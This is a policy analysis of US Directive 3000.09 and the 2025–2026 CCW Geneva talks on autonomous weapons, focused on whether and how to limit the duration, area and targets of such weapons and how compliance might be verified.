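Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before it is fielded, or made available for operations. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before development, they must verify, among other things, that the design keeps engagements within the intended time and area, that it accounts for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target, and that there are plans for realistic tests. Before fielding, they check the test results, the training and the final legal review.

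Semi-autonomous weapons skip this process, so the definition of "semi-autonomous" matters a great deal. A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and the weapon chooses among them. All tanks of one model do not count as a specific group. A missile sent against a tank platoon that a scout saw at a bridge is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent against any tank of a given model in a valley is autonomous.

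The definition also covers homing missiles that find their target after launch. They count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures to "maximize the probability" that the seeker, when it switches on, will have only the selected targets in view. The category therefore depends partly on limits on where and when the seeker operates. If it switches on over a 500-metre stretch of road that holds only the selected tanks, an operator has in effect chosen the targets, but if it switches on early, over 5 kilometres of road with other traffic, the missile may strike something nobody selected. The directive gives no minimum probability.

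Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, reports that the military has fielded some weapons as semi-autonomous even though they can technically act autonomously, and that only policy keeps them in that category. Commanders need approval to use them in any other way. As with the Kargu-2 in Libya, an outsider would struggle to tell whether a crew had used one autonomously.

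The directive also exempts these weapons from senior approval:

- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, by shooting at objects rather than people when an attack is too fast or too large to handle by hand
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way
- non-lethal weapons such as jammers, when crews use them against equipment.

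Most of the exempt supervised weapons are air defences. Patriot would have qualified, even though its broad criteria contributed to the loss of the Tornado in 2003. The 2023 version extends the exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles, where a slower response would mean losing equipment rather than lives. It also covers networked defence in which the weapon is not at the base it protects, so its crew may know less about the surroundings. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements on time, area and testing, but the most senior officials do not check that they do.

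An approved weapon needs a new review if its software, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from those that officials approved. Each version is compared with the approved one rather than the previous one. In principle, this prevents many small changes from adding up unnoticed, but someone has to keep making the comparison and decide what "substantially" means. California's rule for driverless taxis is much clearer because it requires approval for any new area or road type.

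It is hard to say how the reviews have worked. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding that, seven years after the process began, no weapon was known to have gone through senior review. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or perhaps all the weapons that might have needed it were exempted or classed as semi-autonomous.

In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review. Read literally, the 2012 version required three officials to request a waiver together, whereas any one of four can now request it. The 2012 version also said that a waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 version omits this exclusion, but it separately requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews, and the waiver clause does not mention that requirement. A waiver also leaves in place the general duty to keep engagements within the intended time and area, but it removes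 the senior officials' check that the designers have met this duty.

### Why there is no maximum number of hours or square kilometres

The directive covers weapons as different as a ship's defensive gun, an air-launched missile and a drone that searches a city, and no single number would suit them all. The model of false engagements from the first section shows why. The inputs below are invented, and they include a 0.01 chance that the weapon mistakes any given lookalike for a target.

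| Mission | Area (km²) | Hours | Lookalikes per km² at the start | New lookalikes per km² per hour | Expected false engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty sea | 1,000 | 4 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.09 |
| City | 1 | 0.25 | 50 | 100 | 0.75 |

The city mission covers a thousandth of the area in a sixteenth of the time, but is expected to produce about eight times as many mistakes. A maximum low enough to rule it out would also ban almost every useful mission at sea. If the maximum were published, enemy radar crews would know how long to keep their radars off.

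This argument is strong against setting one number but weaker against setting several. The Pentagon could adapt the FAA's proposed population-density categories for drone flights. For example, a junior commander could authorise a short search over open sea, while the same search over a town would require a general's approval. Population figures go out of date quickly in a war, so the categories would be rough, but they would still stop a commander from treating a town and a desert alike.

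The main objection to the present rule is that it requires a weapon to stay within its users' intentions but doesn't require those intentions to be narrow. If a commander intends a weapon to attack any suitable target in a province until its battery runs out, a weapon that does so complies with the rule. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) credits the directive with ensuring that weapons "are geographically delimited in use", but this is true only if the people using the weapons want them to be.

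Other duties narrow a commander's choices. The directive requires users to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and an attack across a whole province would be hard to reconcile with the duty to judge each attack. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" might also rule out such an attack, but it has lacked a clear definition, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

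A commander may also leave intentions unstated. A commander who orders a unit to "clear the ridge" may have a definite area in mind but never give it to the operator who programs the weapon. The operator then picks some coordinates or accepts the manufacturer's default. The directive refers to "commander and operator intentions" as though they were always the same, and does not require anyone to write them down for each mission. A rule could require a written area, start time and end time without setting one maximum for all missions. On many missions, somebody already has to enter a search area before launch. Officers also prepare Aegis settings before a ship sails, which shows that some of the work can be done in advance.

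### Testing in realistic conditions

The directive requires tests showing that a weapon works as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Testers must look for unexpected behaviour, try cyberattacks, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI with new data. After fielding a weapon, the armed service that owns it must watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more tests.

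Directive 3000.09 calls for reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but it gives no figure for an acceptable level. The 1996 protocol on mines, by contrast, specifies how many mines may fail to destroy themselves. The directive reasonably adds that reducing unintended engagements does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. But officials must decide what level is acceptable, and the number of trials they need depends heavily on that level, as the arithmetic of testing driverless taxis showed.

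An Air Force experiment shows that tests can mislead when their conditions are too narrow. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described a target-recognition model that had done well on images taken from the angle used in its training. When the Air Force gave it images from a different angle, it was right only about 25% of the time, but its confidence stayed high. This was one official's account of one experimental model, and image recognition has improved a great deal since. But a model's confidence still reflects how strongly an image matches the patterns it has learned, and an unfamiliar image can strongly match the wrong pattern.

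Such a model would defeat the rule that a weapon must stop or ask. Suppose that a drone asks its operator for help whenever its confidence falls below 80%. If it reports 90% confidence in every image from the new angle but is right only a quarter of the time, it will make 75 mistakes in 100 identifications without ever asking for help. A limit on area and duration would not prevent this, since a drone can approach the same road from the side or from directly above. The commander would also need to restrict the angle of approach. The directive's "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" would allow that, provided that the testers had found the weakness and told the commander.

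CSIS reported in 2025 that Ukrainian models need continuous battlefield data, which suggests that the problem persists. Larger models might cope better with a change of season or camouflage. But Ukrainian developers can check their models' results against new combat footage almost immediately, whereas the US military would have to anticipate many of the changes before a war began.

The Pentagon's capacity for this testing is doubtful. The 2012 version of the rule required new tests after any change to a fielded weapon. Under the 2023 version, much of this testing depends on directions from the department's operational test office. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The office could concentrate on the riskiest weapons, but software that changes every few weeks needs more testing, and the cut would leave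 fewer people to order it and judge the results.

The directive also relies on a separate plan for responsible AI, including for its definition of "robust AI". *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) summarises an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office on the plan's progress. In April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were still incomplete. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February, and the council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said that other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI, had kept the division from organising the meetings.

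*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) adds that officials told the auditors that AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. The projects the GAO surveyed included target recognition and counter-camouflage, where distribution shift is a particular danger. This does not prove that a particular weapon is unsafe, but it makes it harder to accept claims of "sufficient confidence" without evidence.

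### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

The Pentagon did not replace the directive in 2025. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article from the final week before the deadline, noted that the president had asked for faster adoption of AI while preserving the chain of command. No new version appears to have become public by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether the department finished one. The 2023 version is the latest known text.

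Gallego warned in the letter that a quick rewrite of the directive could endanger American and allied troops if it sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. This worry has some support, because the directive's main safeguards are reviews and tests that take time. But there are also good reasons to update the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that links sensors, target selection and weapons should count as a weapon system in its own right. At present, a program might choose targets for dozens of separate weapons, each within its own area and time limit, without anyone reviewing the program as a weapon.

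The memorandum also requires the directive to be reviewed every year. CSIS describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle, although the department already had to reissue, cancel or recertify the 2012 version within five years. Annual reviews suit software that changes quickly, but they could lead officials to approve a weapon's development under one set of rules and its fielding under another.

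Suppliers have also tried to set limits, by restricting what the military may use their products for. According to the Arms Control Association, the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes in early 2026 that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use", designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. According to The Next Web, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The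 law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in mid-November that the September ruling still stood, and the court appears not to have decided on a rehearing by early December. A limit on purpose is cruder than a limit on area or time, since it would bar an autonomous weapon from an empty sea as well as from a city. But a supplier that cannot see where the military uses its model has few other limits available.

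Congress may turn parts of the directive into law, which would prevent the Pentagon from changing them on its own. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the existing reviews compulsory and set criteria for testing. The draft would require weapons to allow human supervision and intervention, and to keep records of how they selected targets. As the Arms Control Association describes them, these requirements concern supervision and records more than where or for how long a weapon may operate. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so officials could learn from cases in which a weapon left its intended area but hit nothing.

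## The Geneva talks on limits of duration and area

Directive 3000.09 binds only the US military. The main attempt to agree on international limits is in Geneva, where the 128 parties to the CCW discuss autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts. Every party can take part, and the Group adopts texts by consensus, so a single government can block a sentence. In September 2026, after three years of drafting, the Group adopted its most detailed text so far. The text apparently still mentions limits on duration and area, but the Group removed several clauses that would have made those limits firmer.

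### What the ICRC asked for

In 2021 the ICRC proposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot predict well enough. For all other autonomous weapons, it wanted limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which armies may use them, such as allowing them only where there are no civilians. It argued for such rules again in its position paper of December 2025.

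By August 2026 the experts had a nearly finished draft. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments to keep its contents and add two rules. One would ban weapons that a person's presence triggers. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would be unlikely to strike civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces would adopt these weapons. The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

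These objects remain lawful targets throughout a long mission, whereas a bus or truck might not. But, as with the Harpy's radars, the restriction would not protect people near the target.

### The drafts of 2023 and 2025

The Group's 2023 report already recommended that states limit, when necessary, the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. Each state would decide when a limit was necessary.

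Later that year, the CCW's parties gave the Group the new task of drafting "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Delegates could therefore write rules without first agreeing whether the result would be a treaty. The Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, gathered their proposals into a "rolling text", which he kept revising. In September 2025, Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to start negotiating from this text.

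The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) had two clauses on time and place. Under the first, states should ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. States could do this by limiting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake by itself. Under the second, states should confine the weapon to "a defined perimeter" and restrict its use to "military objects".

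The perimeter clause was the stricter of the two because it called for a boundary on every mission. Its reference to "military objects" was ambiguous. The ICRC took the phrase to mean military objectives by nature, which would rule out attacking a house that soldiers are using. A government could also read it as covering any lawful target, and then the phrase would add nothing to existing law.

Both clauses used the verb "should", so a commander who set no time limit would have ignored a recommendation but broken no rule. The draft was firmer about the purpose of the limits. It prohibited the use of a weapon if users could not anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires.

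### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The perimeter clause disappeared first. The December draft listed five measures for human control, but in its August paper the ICRC refers to only four in the July draft and regrets the loss of the restriction on targets. The Chair then left the limit on the number of engagements out of a compromise proposal during the final week of talks.

The Group adopted its report on 4 September, in a session that ran past midnight. The South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 compared the published report with a June draft and found that many safeguards had been removed (*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나*, 2026).

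| Provision | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on duration, area and types of target | "Should" | Apparently kept, probably not as a duty |
| Limit on the number of engagements | "Should" | Gone |
| Defined perimeter and military objects only | "Should" | Apparently gone since July |
| No significant change to mission parameters by the weapon itself | "Should" | Gone |
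| No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects | "Prohibited" | Gone |

The evidence that duration and area stayed in the text is indirect. China had asked the Group to delete both, but neither Hankyoreh 21 nor Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists them among the losses. On 3 September, the Chair described what appears to be this measure as essentially in line with the 2023 report, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

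The paragraph containing these measures probably used a weaker verb than "must". On the last afternoon, Turkey listed paragraphs that used "must" and did not include this one, though it said its list was incomplete. Earlier in the week, Norway had praised an opening sentence that made the measures neither mandatory nor optional.

One draft paragraph covered making, buying, stockpiling and transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The Chair deleted it because delegations disagreed over whether to use "shall" or "should". He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have.

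The loss of the clause on mission parameters could matter a great deal for limits on area. For example, a commander might confine a drone to 20 square kilometres, and its software, after finding nothing, might extend the search to 40. The December draft asked states to prevent such changes unless a person intervened. Belgium thought a later version was still too loose because the person approving the change might work for the manufacturer. Israel wanted to bar only changes that would violate humanitarian law, since a system may lawfully update itself within constraints that people have already set. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey still referred to the clause on the final afternoon, so the Group apparently removed it in the last hours.

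The most important clause deleted was probably the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects. Israel argued that the law requires attackers to make a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not require them to foresee the weapon's own effects. The United States considered the clause redundant because another clause already required users to obey international law. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text without objection and fully reflected existing duties. If the United States was right, the deletion changed little in law, because indiscriminate attacks remain illegal. But it removed the clearest statement of why an autonomous weapon needs limits on where and how long it operates.

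The adopted definition also affects which weapons the measures cover. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that a "system" may now be a loose network of sensors, computers and weapons whose membership changes from one strike to the next. This makes an area limit harder to write, since a drone may stay inside the boundary while acting on data from a sensor far outside it. The definition includes a weapon that chooses its targets from a whole class of objects, but the Chair also recorded that it excludes a weapon sent against a particular formation that soldiers have identified, much as Directive 3000.09 would.

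### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment"

The December draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which became "control and human judgment" in the final report. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that delegations argued about the word order for much of the last week.

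Israel had objected to the older phrase because it might suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement when they design the system, set its parameters, plan the mission and activate the weapon. Britain argued that armed forces use many kinds of control, over people and over equipment, and that human judgement is the part that must remain.

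Pakistan answered that people take all of these measures, since it is people "who bound the geographic area", limit the duration and set the target profile. It warned that if the text attached "human" only to "judgment", somebody could read it as allowing a machine to control itself. China, Sri Lanka and others also wanted to restore the earlier word order. Belgium added that "human judgment and control" was already a retreat from the "meaningful human control" that many states had first demanded.

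The Chair tried to satisfy both sides by adding that human beings exercise the control, directly or indirectly. On 3 September he said many delegations found the paragraph on control and judgement acceptable as it stood, but some still had concerns. Norway and Bulgaria were willing to accept the new order if the rest of the package stayed strong.

The more important disagreement was about when people must make their judgement. The Chair's proposal allowed people to control a weapon indirectly if they determined, from the anticipated effects, that its use would comply with humanitarian law. Norway objected that this suggested a decision before activation would always be enough, whereas the law requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Ireland and Norway wanted people to remain able to act on their judgement while the weapon was operating.

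Singapore thought this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. Norway replied that people must be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one, but that it was not asking for constant control.

Singapore's objection is strong for short engagements but weak for long ones, because little is likely to change during a ten-second interception, while much can change during a nine-hour search. If one decision before launch is enough, the duration depends on how far ahead the commander is willing to predict. Under Norway's approach, a commander who expects to lose contact with a weapon could let it search only for as long as the original judgement is likely to hold. This would limit duration without setting a fixed number of hours.

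The United States acknowledged that long periods might pass between a person's judgement and a strike, and proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement "to the extent feasible". Jamming weakens this safeguard because it makes intervention least feasible on flights where nobody can see what has changed.

### What governments want from the limits

Governments range roughly from those that want every listed measure applied to every mission to those that want no new rules. The ICRC, which takes part as an observer, is near the strict end. It told the Group that all the measures are necessary for every autonomous weapon, even though the details will differ. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional. Denmark welcomed the deletion of the limit on the number of engagements, but Nigeria, Norway, Egypt and others wanted the limit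 restored. Norway valued it because a weapon that had reached the limit would need new approval before striking again.

Australia, Canada and Israel regarded the measures as a list of tools from which states would choose according to the circumstances. Australia said it could not support wording that made the measures compulsory in all cases.

The United States opposes a treaty but favours some limits. American delegates considered "can limit" too weak, because people *need* to limit a weapon's effects where the law requires it. They proposed wording that named limits on duration and geographic scope among the ways to reduce civilian harm, and they wanted to add changing the time or place of an attack. They regarded a responsible human chain of command, an assessment of the expected harm, and measures to limit that harm as always necessary.

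But they rejected a requirement that people be able to deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner", arguing that humanitarian law sets no abstract time limit on how long a weapon may operate. Instead, they suggested deactivating the weapon, where feasible, once it no longer served its military purpose. They took this from the CCW's rule on scattered anti-vehicle mines, which is much looser than the 30-day and 120-day limits for anti-personnel mines. A loitering munition that searches for radars arguably serves its purpose as long as there might be a radar to find, so this test would seldom end a mission early.

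China found the references to scale, duration and geographical scope "quite limiting" and wanted to keep only the reference to types of target. It argued that an attack is lawful if it meets the principles of humanitarian law, and that armies can meet those principles in different ways on different battlefields.

At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia accepted that human control is important but held that each state should choose its own forms and methods. It saw no convincing case for extra restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harm that war causes. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal duties and should not become the basis for a treaty.

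Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the outcome was well below its expectations. Austria still wanted to negotiate a treaty from the text. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the report, but it also considers the text a sufficient foundation for a treaty.

### Fixed numbers and flexible limits

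The ICRC told the Group that the proposed measures set no maximum area or duration. No single number of hours or square kilometres would suit both an empty sea and a city. The dispute is over whether users must set some limit on every mission, and what that limit must achieve.

Sri Lanka warned that under flexible limits, armed forces could cite the "operational context" to lower the standard whenever it became inconvenient. The Geneva proposals would differ greatly in how they treat, for example, a hypothetical order to search 3,000 square kilometres of farmland and towns for nine hours and destroy any truck.

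| Proposed rule | Would it stop the mission? |
|---|---|
| Limit the types of target (China) | No, because "trucks" is a type |
| Set a limit on area and duration | No, because the order contains both |
| Require fresh approval after a set number of engagements (Norway) | No, but it would stop a long run of mistakes |
| Attack only military objectives by nature (ICRC) | Yes, because an ordinary truck becomes a target only through its use |
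| Attack only if people can anticipate and limit the effects (December draft) | Yes, unless the commander knows a great deal about the traffic |

Requiring a limit on area and duration therefore achieves little if the commander can choose any limit. Two rules would stop this mission, one restricting the targets and one requiring foreseeable effects, but neither appears to be in the final report. Existing law would probably forbid the order anyway, because the order makes no real attempt to distinguish military trucks from civilian ones. But a commander who gave a less extreme order could more easily argue that it was lawful.

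States could get round the choice between fixed and flexible limits by fixing the acceptable risk instead of the number of hours. Suppose that an area contains no civilians when a mission begins, and that the army accepts a 5% chance of one arriving before it ends. If civilians arrive at random, at an average rate of λ an hour, the longest permissible mission is

T = −ln(0.95)/λ ≈ 0.051/λ

The arrival rates below are invented for illustration.

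| Place | Average arrivals of civilians | Longest mission |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sea | One every 1,000 hours | 51 hours |
| Country track | One every 10 hours | 31 minutes |
| Busy road | Ten an hour | 18 seconds |

The same standard would allow two days at sea and almost no time on a busy road. To justify a longer limit, a commander would have to produce an estimate of the traffic rather than just cite the context. The estimate might be wrong or dishonest, and governments would argue over the 5%. Still, the United States already says that users must always assess the expected harm to civilians. Asking them to write down that assessment and derive the time limit from it would be a modest further step.

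### Checking whether armies keep to the limits

Inspectors can check a ban on a type of weapon by looking for the weapon. They can count mines in a depot, and a forbidden mine in a field shows that somebody broke the rule. A limit on how a weapon is used is much harder to check. If a commander allowed a drone to search for 20 minutes and it searched for 40, the wreckage would look the same as if it had stopped on time. As with the Kargu-2 in Libya, investigators may not be able to tell whether the weapon chose its own target.

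Mission records are the obvious remedy, and drafts from mid-2026 provided a basis for them by requiring weapons to be traceable. A delegate from the University of Nottingham defined this as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions. Italy called traceability an important safeguard against unintended engagements. Russia, India and Israel objected that such terms were unclear, and the word "traceability" does not appear in the final report. Moon A-young of the South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, who followed the talks in Geneva, told Hankyoreh 21 that the deletion left investigators with a weaker basis for finding out what went wrong in an accident.

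Governments also have reasons to keep records secret. A record that shows where a weapon searched, for how long and for what would help an enemy avoid the next weapon. Turkey insisted that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

Cryptography could ease this conflict. Before launch, a computer would turn the order and some random data into a short code called a hash. The order would include the area, the start and end times, the target types and the software version. The army would send only the code to a neutral body, which could not work out the order from it. If a strike were later disputed, the army would hand over the order and the random data, and the neutral body would compute the code again. Changing a single coordinate would produce a different code, so the neutral body could detect whether the army had rewritten the order after the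 strike.

However, a matching code proves only what somebody ordered, not whether the weapon followed the order or whether the commander had looked for civilians in the area. If the weapon loses satellite navigation, its own log may record the wrong route. An army could also refuse to hand over the order.

The most serious weakness is that an army can leave missions unregistered. Suppose it flies 10,000 missions and breaks its limits on 100 of them. Inspectors who examined 300 missions at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one violation. If they could recognise only half of the violations they examined, they would need to examine about 600 missions for the same chance of finding one. But if the army never registered those 100 missions, the inspectors could examine all the others and find no violations. To detect the missing missions, they would need an independent count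 of launches, perhaps from comparing the munitions the army bought with those it still has in store.

Records are therefore more useful for disciplining an army's own units than for catching a government that wants to cheat. They could also help an honest government defend itself, since an order registered before a disputed strike is much more convincing than one produced afterwards.

### Two more years of drafting

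The September report went to the CCW's Review Conference, which the parties hold every few years to decide on future work. By then, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 CCW parties, a little over half of the treaty's membership. Austria argued beforehand that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the remaining disputes. Russia wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion.

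The conference needed consensus, so a majority was not enough. On 21 November 2026 the parties agreed to keep working towards international rules, but not to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. Both governments had long argued that existing law was sufficient, as ThePrint reported in March. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the two governments as reluctant to accept binding rules, which most states favoured.

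The experts will continue drafting until 2028, the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported. The conference left it to them to recommend whether the rules should be legally binding.
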